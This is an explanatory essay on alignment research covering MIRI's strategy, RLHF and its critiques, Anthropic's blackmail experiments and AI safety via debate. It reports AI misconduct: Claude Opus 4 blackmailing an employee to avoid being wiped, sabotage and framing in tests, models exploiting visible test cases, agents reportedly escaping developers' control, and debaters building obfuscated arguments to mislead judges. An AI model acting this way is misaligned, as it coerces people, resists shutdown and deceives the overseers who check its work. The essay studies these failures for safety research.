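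The prospects looked better in 2026 than when MIRI changed course. In September a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over the risk of extinction, and *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in the following days. MIRI has also collected statements by the Chinese government and prominent people in China that show a willingness to cooperate on AI. Still, calling for a slowdown is much easier than signing a treaty, and a slowdown is much less than MIRI wants. Other advisers would not commit to stopping at all. Clark, in *Import AI 473*, describes a paper by the research organisation RAND recommending that the United States spend money on keeping all its options open, because nobody knows which strategy is best.

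Some critics reject the premise. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Yudkowsky and Soares had published that September, offered almost no empirical evidence for its central claims. The critics run Mechanize, an AI company, so they have an interest in the debate, but their complaint is fair insofar as no observation of today's models could settle what a superintelligence would do. The complaint also applies to confident assurances that AI will be safe. A year after the book, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, pointed to AI agents that had escaped their developers' control at OpenAI and broken into other companies' systems. These incidents make it harder to claim that AI will do as its makers intend, but they are weaker evidence for extinction,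 since people noticed and survived them.

Other researchers share much of MIRI's diagnosis and still do technical work. When MIRI announced its change of strategy, one of its researchers dissented, arguing that research was what MIRI did best over the longer term. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher in 2020, is now an alignment science lead at Anthropic. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that when Coxon resigned and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic did not have a plan yet. Hubinger and MIRI agree that no adequate method exists, but disagree about what a person who believes this should do. That depends on how much time is left, how likely a treaty is, and what that person is good at, so MIRI may have been right to leave research even if Hubinger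 was right to stay in it.

MIRI's change of strategy also gave donors a new version of the problem that Open Philanthropy had in 2016. At the end of 2024, MIRI had about $16 million, enough for just over two years, and did not know how many of its research donors would fund a campaign. During its next fundraiser, someone from MIRI conceded in the comments on MIRI (2025) that its past work would not help outsiders much in judging its future projects, because it planned to do things it had never tried. The main exception was the book, which became a bestseller.

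By late 2026 MIRI's position had hardened. It now states that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency" and that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment. Soares, now its president, thinks it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left, and has not paid into his retirement account for a decade, as Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. If governments agreed to a halt, they would have to judge whether a proposed alignment method was good enough to make ending it safe, and they would face the same shortage of qualified and disinterested reviewers that Open Philanthropy had met.

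## RLHF: a method kept in use by people who accept the objections

MIRI's leaders stopped their research because they no longer expected it to work. Paul Christiano began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017 even though he expected its simple versions to run into difficulties and perhaps fail completely. He still accepts many of the objections to RLHF but thinks the work was worth doing.

### How comparisons become a reward

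A rater compares two answers to the same question and picks one. The reward model gives every answer y a score r(y). Developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Under the model, two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, and a response that scores 1 point higher has a 73 per cent chance. Developers adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

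They then train the chatbot to maximise the average, over its own answers, of

r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

Here π(y) is the probability that the chatbot now gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability before this training. The second term is the penalty for drifting from the original model, and β sets its strength. Casper and colleagues note that without a penalty, language models often learn to produce nonsense that the reward model scores highly. If training finds the best balance between reward and penalty, each answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r(y)/β).

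Suppose someone asks whether 8,051 is a prime number. Answer A is wrong but sounds thorough: yes, because it is odd and cannot be divided by 3, 5, 7, 11 or 13. Answer B is right but hesitant: probably not, since it looks like 83 times 97. The raters have a minute for each comparison, and 80 out of 100 prefer A. The reward model therefore learns to score A higher than B by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If the original chatbot gave A 30 per cent of the time and B the rest, the result depends on β:

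| Strength of the penalty (β) | Chance of the wrong answer after training |
|---|---|
| 10 | 33% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 87% |
| 0.1 | More than 99.9% |

A strong penalty limits the damage, but it would limit the improvement just as much if the raters had preferred the right answer, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true.

### Problems that RLHF can and cannot fix

A developer could deal with the prime number by giving the raters calculators, but that would not help if the question were whether a long program contained a security hole that no rater could find. Casper and colleagues separate 13 tractable problems from 10 fundamental ones largely on this basis. The robotic hand that fooled its raters counts as tractable because they only lacked information. Raters with harmful opinions and raters who deliberately corrupt the data are also on the tractable list.

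The fundamental problems include raters' inability to judge hard tasks. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people checked a model's summaries with no time limit and still missed more than half of the critical errors. Raters can also be misled, so training rewards a model for sounding confident when it is wrong. Even a reward model trained on correct labels may generalise from them incorrectly, and optimising hard against an imperfect reward tends to make the real results worse.

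Another fundamental problem is that a comparison does not record how much better one answer is. Casper and colleagues imagine one kind of action that raters always value at 1, and another that they value at 10 in 40 per cent of cases and, because they overlook its merits, at 0 in the rest. The first kind wins 60 per cent of the comparisons, although the second is worth 4 on average even by the raters' own valuations. In the studies that Casper and colleagues cite, raters agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63 to 77 per cent of the time. Developers usually treat this disagreement as noise, so the majority's preference similarly prevails.

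RLHF can have fundamental problems in this sense and still be useful, and Casper and colleagues do not ask anyone to abandon it. They list partial replacements, such as training on hand-picked good answers or having an AI help with the ratings, but doubt that any single method is enough. For example, an AI that helps with the ratings would itself have to be aligned first. They mainly propose using several safeguards that fail in different ways. If three checks each miss one in ten dangerous outputs, and their misses are independent, together they miss one in a thousand. If all three depend on raters with the same blind spot, they may still miss one in ten. Casper and colleagues admit that independence will be hard to achieve, because other methods share many of RLHF's problems.

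They also want companies to disclose how they chose their raters, how they handled disagreement and what outside auditors found. Disclosure would be a small burden for a company that trusts its method, and outsiders could use the information to check the method without having a better one.

### Christiano's first step

Christiano's defence, *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, appeared in January 2023. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI was to have people evaluate its actions, perhaps with AI help, and train it to take the actions they rated highly. The two main difficulties he saw were that consequences are hard to evaluate and that a system might behave well in training and later turn on its makers too quickly for them to react.

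He hoped to deal with these difficulties by adding to the method. One addition was amplification, in which a person answers a hard question with the help of several copies of an AI, each working on a smaller part. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself, and the person can use the improved copies on harder questions. Another addition was debate, and Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI in 2017 planning to start with RLHF and then move on to debate.

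These methods all need a model that can learn from expensive human judgements. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers Christiano talked to thought this was impractical for mundane reasons, so they weren't interested in its deeper problems. His first project showed it was practical. In one demonstration, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

Christiano gave other reasons for building the simple version first. It is hard to interest people in a speculative flaw of a method that nobody has tried, and researchers learn more from watching the method fail than from predicting that it will. By building it, they also learn how to make complicated training schemes work. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky often dismissed plans as too complicated when some were not much more complex than RLHF with AI assistants for the raters. But he did not think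 all RLHF research counted as alignment research, and he wanted each project to come with an argument that it would help with an important failure.

He considered the objection that RLHF hides problems, because it removes behaviour that looks bad but leaves bad behaviour that looks good to raters. He replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, or deliberately train with weak raters and have stronger ones check the results, which produces realistic examples of a model misleading its overseers. That is a good answer for researchers, but it doesn't help customers, who see only the finished product.

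Others worried that RLHF would give developers a false sense of security. Christiano thought this was too optimistic, because it assumed that developers without RLHF would look for a deep solution. He expected them to use cruder patches or adopt RLHF later. He is probably right about most companies. But his reply only addresses what developers would have done without RLHF, and those who use it may still trust it more than they should.

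### How much did RLHF speed up AI?

The objection that RLHF hastened dangerous AI produced the longest argument. The commenter Christiano calls Oliver, who estimated that ChatGPT led to $10 billion of extra investment, thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a great deal and that OpenAI had made it free and easy to talk to. He still thought imitation would have done about as well as RLHF.

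The evidence on this point was poor. OpenAI had released two versions of one model, and only the later one used RLHF. Christiano thought the difference between them was modest, but they may also have differed in other ways, such as their data. Another comment cited Sydney, Microsoft's erratic chatbot of early 2023, as an example of what a company gets without RLHF, but this relied on a guess about how Microsoft had trained it.

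There had been earlier signs that RLHF was commercially important. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a blog post about a 2022 OpenAI model, predicted that even people who cared only about capabilities would be interested, because a version with 1.3 billion parameters had performed as well as a model with 175 billion. Performance here largely meant raters' preferences, which RLHF trains a model to satisfy, but satisfying preferences also matters commercially because customers have them.

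Oliver and Christiano moved closer to agreement. Oliver explained that by AI investment he meant a total of $200 to $500 billion in 2023, so $10 billion was an increase of 2 to 5 per cent. Christiano accepted this. He estimated that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed advanced AI by 1 to 4 weeks, while Oliver estimated 8 to 16. Oliver credited at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

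These are guesses by two people with opposite views of the work, and the true figure could lie outside both ranges. Oliver also worried that Google and Microsoft had joined the race and might make regulation harder, which a number of weeks doesn't account for.

Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and then catch up abruptly, with less time to study systems close to the dangerous ones. He compared keeping AI unhelpful in order to slow it down with keeping taxes painful so that voters will oppose new ones. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a delay in AI could itself be valuable if alignment researchers used the time well.

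### What a first-step argument needs

People often defend a flawed agenda as a necessary first step. Proof that the agenda will fail alone does not necessarily refute this defence, since its supporters never expected it to succeed alone. But they then need to show several other things.

The later steps must have a real chance of working. Christiano agreed, writing that if the whole approach were impractical, that would be "a pretty powerful argument against RLHF". He did not think critics had shown that it was impractical. Most of their arguments apply only to systems above human level, and he thought it unclear how far above. He also thought the existing arguments that a model would learn to deceive its trainers could justify a probability of 50 per cent but not 90. These are reasonable grounds for pursuing the approach, but a 50 per cent chance of deception would be far too high to justify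 releasing a powerful system.

The case for taking the first step early also depends on whether doing so brings the later steps forward. Christiano conceded in the discussion that he had expected debate and similar methods to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and was wrong by a factor of about a hundred. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 either. He called this the most compelling argument against the work's impact, because researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on methods better suited to small models.

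One commenter thought Christiano was being inconsistent. If other people would have developed RLHF anyway, he could hardly be blamed for its harm, but he could not take credit for its benefits either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, as it does in most of science. This applies to harm as well as benefits. If he brought RLHF forward by two years, he is responsible for two extra years of work on its flaws and two extra years of commercial use. His concession means researchers could use less of that time for the next step than he had hoped.

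Finally, somebody has to take the next step. Christiano did by returning to theory in 2021, and Irving did by continuing with debate. Companies had less reason to, because they could sell the result of the first step.

### What developers changed

Developers and researchers have since revised nearly every part of the method. Casper and colleagues described most of these revisions in 2023, though some became common only later.

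| Change | What it replaces | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems help rate answers | Some of the human judgement | The assisting AI can be wrong or misaligned |
| Raters judge each step of a solution | A single verdict on the whole answer | Somebody must be able to judge the steps |
| Developers train directly on comparisons | The separate reward model | Raters' approval is still the standard |
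| A program checks the outcome, for example by running tests | The rater | The model may pass the check without doing the task |
| The model studies written principles and reasoned examples | Comparisons, for part of the training | Later training still uses rewards |

Casper and colleagues define RLHF as requiring a reward model, so training directly on comparisons doesn't count. But the persuasive answer about 8,051 would win those comparisons just as easily. Since a method can fall outside the definition and still have the same fault, critics should object to the reliance on raters' approval rather than to RLHF by name.

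Automatic checks remove the raters, but they are imperfect too. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveys 373 studies and treats reward models and benchmark scores as the same kind of problem, because both are measures that can improve while the thing they stand for does not. Ulurmak and Kurban mention reports of leading models that exploited visible test cases instead of completing the task. They add that such examples do not show how common the behaviour is, and that the failures in their survey need not share one cause. So it would be unfair to blame RLHF for all of these failures, and equally wrong to think that developers had solved the problem by replacing the rater.

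### Claude and the blackmail test

Anthropic's experience with its Claude models is a good test of whether the repairs go beyond individual cases. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. In one, an AI that handles email learns that an employee is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in up to 96 per cent of trials.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) investigated whether Anthropic's training had caused such behaviour by accidentally rewarding it, but concluded that the training had mostly failed to discourage it. Nearly all of Claude 4's alignment training had used RLHF on ordinary chats, in which the model had no tools to act with. This had been enough for chatbots but not for agents that act by themselves. A model can behave badly in new conditions even if every reward in training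 was correct, a general problem that Casper and colleagues had listed as fundamental in 2023.

Kutasov and colleagues first generated about ten thousand transcripts in which an AI behaved well in dilemmas much like those in the tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. Its average rate of misbehaviour, across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime, fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. They also tried choosing the transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used for RLHF, which worked even less well. They believe that this model had not learned what good behaviour looks like in such situations. If so, it failed in the same situations as the chatbot it was meant to correct.

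Training on answers that also explained the ethical reasons for behaving well reduced the misbehaviour rate to about 3 per cent. The researchers then wrote conversations less like the test, in which a user, not the AI, faced a dilemma and asked for advice. Claude drafted the replies and then rewrote them to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. This data produced the same improvement as the best of the earlier sets with one twenty-eighth of the text. Without the final rewriting, the rate was 19 per cent, so the quality of the replies mattered far more than the choice of topic.

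Training on the advice data also improved the model's results on a separate, broader assessment, which training on the test-like dilemmas had not done. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories did not mention blackmail in particular. The gains from such documents persisted when Kutasov and colleagues then trained the models with rewards.

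Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same research, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score is weak evidence, because Anthropic had trained it on similar dilemmas. Sonnet 4.5 had the same training and almost never resorted to blackmail on the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which lacked that training. The later models' scores are more informative, though Anthropic admits that its audits cannot rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic.

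Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods replace reward-based training. They do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating, and they think full alignment will need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution. Their concern about rewards is close to the original objection to RLHF.

### An impossibility argument

Some critics think further repairs will run into a mathematical limit. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that RLHF faces a trilemma, because no system can at once represent a large and diverse population, withstand manipulation and changed conditions, and remain practical to train. In their example, raters in San Francisco like a direct answer that raters in Tokyo find rude. Adding raters from Tokyo makes the data less consistent, and the usual remedies for inconsistent data pull the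 model back towards the majority's preferences.

Their lower bound on the computation required contains the factor 2^d, where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe the context. Each added dimension doubles the bound, and 50 of them multiply it by about a thousand trillion. They estimate that companies use 1,000 to 10,000 samples, while true global representation would take 10 million to 100 million.

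The argument is much weaker than the theorems about perceptrons. Sahoo and colleagues call a model representative if the population's average opinion of it is close to the reward model's estimate. But averages are easy to estimate, however large the population. If people rate one fixed model on a scale from 0 to 1, about 18,400 randomly chosen people are enough to find the average to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. Training requires more than judging one fixed model, but population size is not the reason it takes so many resources. An average can also be accurate while a minority detests the model, so the definition does not capture the unfairness that Sahoo and colleagues care about. They describe their calculations as sketches based on worst cases, and they have not tested where real systems fall.

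Their informal point that no single score can satisfy people who want opposite things is sound. But neither can a written constitution or an elected parliament, and Casper and colleagues note that democracies face this problem regularly. An objection that applies equally to every alternative gives no reason to switch, though it can still show that a company has promised too much.

Sahoo and colleagues' practical advice is more useful than their bound. They suggest that developers say openly what they have given up. A developer might, for instance, aim at about 30 widely shared values instead of every cultural preference. They also warn companies against using the trilemma as an excuse, since present systems are far from any theoretical limit.

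### Progressive, or repaired case by case?

The answer depends on what one takes as the programme's hard core. If it is the reward model fitted to people's comparisons, the programme has a good record of making models useful. Christiano expected a technique that worked on simulated robots to work on language models too, and it did. The programme's record on alignment is worse. Raters' comparisons of chats did not prepare Claude to act as an agent, and training on near-copies of the failed test fixed one case, much like adding Finnish examples to the lie detector.

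The advice data and the constitution documents did better by Lakatos's standard. Kutasov and colleagues expected lessons about reasons to carry over to situations unlike the training, and their results confirmed this. But the model learned those lessons by imitating text, without anyone comparing answers. The success therefore supports a related idea, that models should learn principles, at least as much as it supports RLHF.

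If the core is Christiano's broader idea of training a model on evaluations of its actions, most of the changes are revisions to the protective belt. They have helped, but the blackmail results do not bear on the most serious objection, because anyone can see that blackmailing Kyle is wrong. The hard cases are those in which people cannot tell good work from bad. In 2023 Christiano listed training on such cases among the kinds of research he was most excited about. Researchers can study a small version now by withholding information from the raters. In the 8,051 example, they would take away the calculators, give the raters an AI assistant, and see whether the raters start to choose the right answer. A method that succeeded on many such questions, including kinds its designers had not prepared for, would have passed a test that ordinary RLHF fails.

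A company has good reason to keep using RLHF for ordinary chatbots. Without it, the company would still need to correct the original model, and users can notice and report many of the remaining faults. That argument does not extend to agents that act without supervision. Claude 4 showed how easily a developer can carry a method over from chatbots to such agents because it has worked so far. Anthropic found the problem in its own tests, and the people in the emails were fictional.

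## Debate: one unsolved objection and two responses

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 for the cases RLHF handles worst, in which people cannot tell good work from bad. Two years later, researchers working on debate found a way to cheat at it that they could not prevent. They published the problem even though they had no better method to offer. Since then, some of them have moved to other work, while Irving and a changing group of colleagues have kept trying to repair the method.

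### Checking an argument too large to read

Suppose someone asks where to go on holiday. One AI system proposes a place, and the other objects that the traveller's passport will not be ready in time. The first replies that faster passport service costs less than the more expensive flight to the other destination. The judge now only has to check two prices, although she could not have compared every flight and visa rule herself.

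Elizabeth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, gave this example in an April 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. She added that one transcript proves little, because the winner may have faced a poor opponent. The hope is that a system trained on many debates learns that honest answers win, after which people can just ask it questions. As in RLHF, a reward model could replace the human judges most of the time.

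The 2018 paper supported this hope with a theorem. Suppose a debater claims that a computation of 2⁵⁰ steps, about a thousand trillion, ends in "yes". She states what the computation looks like halfway through, and her opponent says which half contains a mistake. She then does the same for the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until, after 50 rounds, they disagree about only one step, which the judge can check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge with little time can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

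The proposal also came with a long list of possible problems. After ESRogs (2018) linked to it in a forum post, *AI Safety via Debate*, an early reader, Wei Dai, praised the number of "reasons to worry" in a comment.

### Physics problems and human debaters

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people played the part of the AI systems. Debaters who knew some physics argued about physics problems in front of judges who did not. The judges were recruited online, and to qualify they had to answer five critical reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics question wrong.

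Dishonest debaters soon found ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. In a debate about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, one debater used "the iceberg" to mean sometimes the ice alone and sometimes the ice with the bubble. To prevent this, the researchers added cross-examination, which saves a copy of an AI debater when it makes a statement and lets the opponent ask the copy what it meant. Because the copy has no record of the later debate, it can't tailor its answer to it. The experiments used human debaters, who can't be copied, so a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead. With this rule, Barnes and Christiano extended the theorem to NEXP, a class of problems that is probably larger than PSPACE.

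Another difficulty was overconfidence. If an honest debater gives a claim a 98 per cent chance of being true and a dishonest debater gives it 99.99 per cent, the dishonest one looks better 98 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore replaced simple wins with a score that heavily penalises confident mistakes. Under a logarithmic penalty, for example, the honest debater loses 0.10 points on average and the dishonest one loses 0.18.

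The rules also had to specify who chooses which part of an argument to examine next. A judge would only be guessing, and a dishonest debater would choose irrelevant points. Under the new rules, a debater can give up a small part of her score to choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can keep doing this, because she will win the points back when she reaches it. A dishonest debater facing a sound argument has no mistake to find, so she won't win her points back.

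### A flaw that neither debater can find

The rewards in debate work only if the honest debater knows where the mistake is. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know the conclusion is wrong but neither can say which few of the many steps are flawed.

To defend a false claim F using formal logic, a debater can pick a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, then assert both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, the second is false, and if A is false, only the first is, because logicians count "if A, then F" as true whenever A is false. An opponent who doesn't know whether A is true can't tell which assertion to attack. The debater can split each assertion again in much the same way, and after ten rounds she has 1,024 assertions, exactly one of which is false.

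Barnes and Christiano's best-known example is about RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two large primes. Numbers of this kind protect encrypted messages because finding their factors is so hard, but a quick test can show that a number has factors without finding them. Asked whether RSA-2048 has any, the honest debater says yes, and offers the result of such a test and a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater says no, chooses some number X, and makes two claims:

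1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X.

The honest debater knows that at least one claim is false. If she could reliably say which, she could repeat the process with other values of X and find a factor, which would break the encryption. So she can only say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest debater's proof that the test works.

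Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would fool a judge. The proof about the test is fairly short, and a judge could learn to distrust arguments that amount to a search for factors. They used the example because it is simple, and were more worried by the physics arguments, which had no such giveaway.

Checking a few steps at random is unlikely to find a single flaw in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is flawed, a judge who checks ten at random finds the flaw 1 per cent of the time. She would have to check 500 for an even chance. Dividing the argument up does not help if the honest debater is also guessing where the flaw is. Suppose the debaters divide the argument into ten parts, choose one, and repeat this twice more until a single step is left. The honest debater has a one in ten chance of choosing correctly each time, so her chance of reaching the flaw is one in 1,000.

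The judge does much better if the argument is robust, meaning that many steps must be wrong for the conclusion to be wrong. If at least 100 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong, ten random checks would find a wrong one about 65 per cent of the time. Barnes and Christiano concluded that people can trust a large argument only if it is robust or small enough to search. They believed that many important decisions cannot be justified by either kind of argument.

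A judge could not ban long and fragile arguments, because honest arguments can also be long and fragile. In two honest arguments from the physics debates, the debaters had written about 30 claims each when less than half the argument was laid out. At the ends of the branches, the largest disagreement was over whether a claim was practically certain or only 96 per cent likely. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of something, which is hard for someone who does not know physics.

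The evidence for this was only suggestive. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct obfuscated arguments for every physics question they had been studying, but they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes told Filan that the team had produced a number of these arguments and "eyeballed them", and that other people need not be convinced. But the objection does not depend on how often human debaters use obfuscated arguments. The RSA-2048 example shows that such arguments are possible, and training by debate would reward a system for discovering how to make them.

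### What the theorem had assumed

The 2018 theorem is still true, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Such a debater could factor RSA-2048 at once and point to the false claim. Nobody had expected real systems to have that power, but Barnes and Christiano had hoped that a system's learned shortcuts would let it find its way through an enormous argument without working through all of it. They came to think this was too optimistic, because a shortcut that finds the right answer may not help find the mistake in an opponent's argument.

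They concluded that if debaters are limited to a moderate amount of computation, people can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. For a problem in this class, one party can write out a complete proof of moderate length, and a judge can check it using some random choices. But if the debaters can write out the whole argument, they hardly need a debate, because they could hand the full text to a model trained to check each step as a person would.

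Experts often know things that they cannot justify with an argument a layperson could follow step by step. A physicist may see that a problem will be easier to solve using energy than forces because she has solved hundreds of similar ones. She could be right to be 90 per cent confident and still have no such argument. Most of an AI system's knowledge may be of this kind.

### Those who left and those who stayed

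Barnes and Christiano wrote, "We don't have a fix", and described two ways forward. Researchers could look for a restricted class of arguments in which debaters reliably find the flaws, or for a way to trust what a model has learned from its data without checking it through debate.

By April 2021 Barnes had stopped working on debate, and Christiano was starting his own research organisation. Barnes told Filan that changes to the rules could not solve this problem and that it needed "a completely different approach". She did not give this as her reason for stopping.

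The different approach she described was Christiano's imitative generalisation. Suppose a model learns to recognise dog breeds from photographs in which all the huskies are standing in snow. It may learn that snow means husky. Under this scheme, the computer would instead search for a written guide that people who know nothing about breeds could use to label the photographs. It would prefer a guide that gives correct labels and seems plausible to these people beforehand. They would reject the rule about snow, and could then use the chosen guide to label new photographs.

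Barnes said they had no version of this that seemed likely to work. For difficult subjects, the guide would be far too long for anyone to read, and people might need something like debate to assess it. So, as in MIRI's case, the alternative to debate was to keep looking for a replacement.

Irving kept working on debate, later at the UK AI Security Institute and then at Resolution. In 2024, he and collaborators including Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind published a protocol that avoids obfuscation by making one debater write out the complete argument, so that an honest opponent can check all of it with a moderate amount of computation. This gives up debate's main attraction, which was that nobody would have to write out the whole argument.

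### Prover and estimator

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, June 2025) presents a protocol that does not need the full argument. Its main idea is that the honest debater should only have to be sensibly unsure about where the flaw is, rather than having to find it.

The two debaters have different jobs. Alice, the prover, answers the question and defends her answer, while Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities. A debate goes like this:

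1. Bob estimates the probability that Alice's main claim is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob says how likely each is to be true.
3. Alice picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong, and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process with that subclaim as the new main claim.
5. In the last round, a human judge decides whether the remaining claim is true.

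In every round, Alice gains points if Bob's new estimates conflict with his previous one in the direction she predicted, and loses points if they conflict in the other. At the end, the same scoring applies to any conflict between the judge's decision and Bob's last estimate. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise each round so that an honest player can make up for earlier losses.

Alice divides the argument of 1,000 steps with one hidden flaw into ten parts. Bob knows from other evidence that her conclusion is false, so he says that exactly one part is wrong and that each has a 90 per cent chance of being right. If Alice bets that 90 per cent is too low for some part, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the rest of the time, which averages zero. She has hidden the flaw from herself as well as from Bob, so she cannot choose a better bet or prove him wrong.

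The protocol is sound in general, meaning that for any strategy Alice uses, there is a Bob who keeps her from profiting, on average, from false answers, and he doesn't need vastly more computation than she does. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a corrected proof, after three of its six authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. Developers could also tell when training had failed, because Alice's average score would stay below a known threshold.

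This guarantee has two limitations. Bob's computation grows with 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims in each round, which is a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. Its procedure for constructing him uses the correct answers, so nobody could run it, and ordinary training might not find him.

### Why honest arguments must be stable

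A protocol that rejects every claim never accepts a false one, so a protocol must also be complete, meaning that an honest Alice can win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that she can if she is able to answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable.

Stability limits how much small errors in subclaims can affect the main conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the main conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of changing. Suppose the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. A quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are. A proof that needs every one of its parts fails if any one is wrong, so its ρ equals the number of parts.

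The argument of 1,000 steps shows what goes wrong without stability. Suppose that all the steps are now correct and Bob is the liar. He says that the conclusion is false, that exactly one of the ten parts is wrong, and that he cannot tell which. He therefore gives each part a 90 per cent chance of being right, as an honest Bob did for the obfuscated argument. Alice picks a part and divides it into ten pieces. Bob gives each piece a 99 per cent chance of being right, then 99.9 per cent in the next round. His estimates are consistent with one another, so Alice gains nothing until the judge confirms the last step, when she gains 0.001.

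Whether Bob benefits from the lie depends on the stakes, which the protocol's designers set by choosing ρ in advance. If ρ is 4, he avoids losing 1/4⁴, or about 0.004, by denying the conclusion at the start, and loses only 0.001 at the end. Lying benefits him, and an honest Alice does worse than she should. If ρ is 10, he avoids losing only 0.0001 and still loses 0.001, so lying hurts him. But the stakes are then so small that developers would need on the order of 1,000 debates to get a useful signal. The whole argument has only 1,000 steps, so if one error can ruin it, the protocol is no better than checking every step.

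A stable argument requires far fewer debates than it has end points. If each of three rounds involved 99 studies with a ρ of 4, the full argument would have 970,299 end points, but developers would need on the order of 4³, or 64, debates. Brown-Cohen and Irving showed that a stable version of an argument exists whenever enough independent evidence supports its basic claims. They left open how often real questions have such evidence, and whether a judge could tell that it is independent.

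### Barnes's reply

Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that she was "really impressed by the technical work" but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found it a bit misleading that the paper's title refers to avoiding obfuscation. Irving agreed with her comment. The July 2026 version keeps the title, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues say in the abstract that they "mitigate" the problem.

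Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, asked her to explain. He suggested that she might have known all along that obfuscation threatened only completeness. In that case she would learn little from the paper, but it should be significant news to most people who had worried about the problem. He also wondered whether she thought an honest Bob would need too much computation in practice.

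She answered that the protocol does not solve the examples in the original post. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, because the difficulty was telling certain honest arguments from dishonest ones. Nobody had denied that a judge could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The example of RSA-2048 supports her. Under the new protocol, the dishonest debater no longer wins by claiming that the number has no factors. But one wrong step can also ruin the honest debater's proof that the test is reliable. Unless the honest debater finds a stable version, she does not win either, even though her proof is correct and she understands it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, for mathematics, debaters write proofs that a computer can check and keep debate for looser questions, but this would not help with a question about an iceberg.

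Pfau was also right that the new result matters. Under the old rules a false argument could win, and a training method that rewards false arguments is worse than one that fails to reward some true ones. Barnes thought it plausible that the honest debaters of 2020 had used poor tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. If so, stable arguments may be more common than her experiments suggested, but only further experiments can show whether they are.

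### How far later work has got

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion depends too delicately on them. Otherwise he picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. Suppose Alice falsely claims that most studies support her. If she says two thirds do, at least a quarter of those she cites must be wrong, so Bob has at least a one in four chance of picking a bad one. If she says only 50 out of 99 do, a single bad study could overturn her majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. He can win instead by objecting that her conclusion could depend on a single study.

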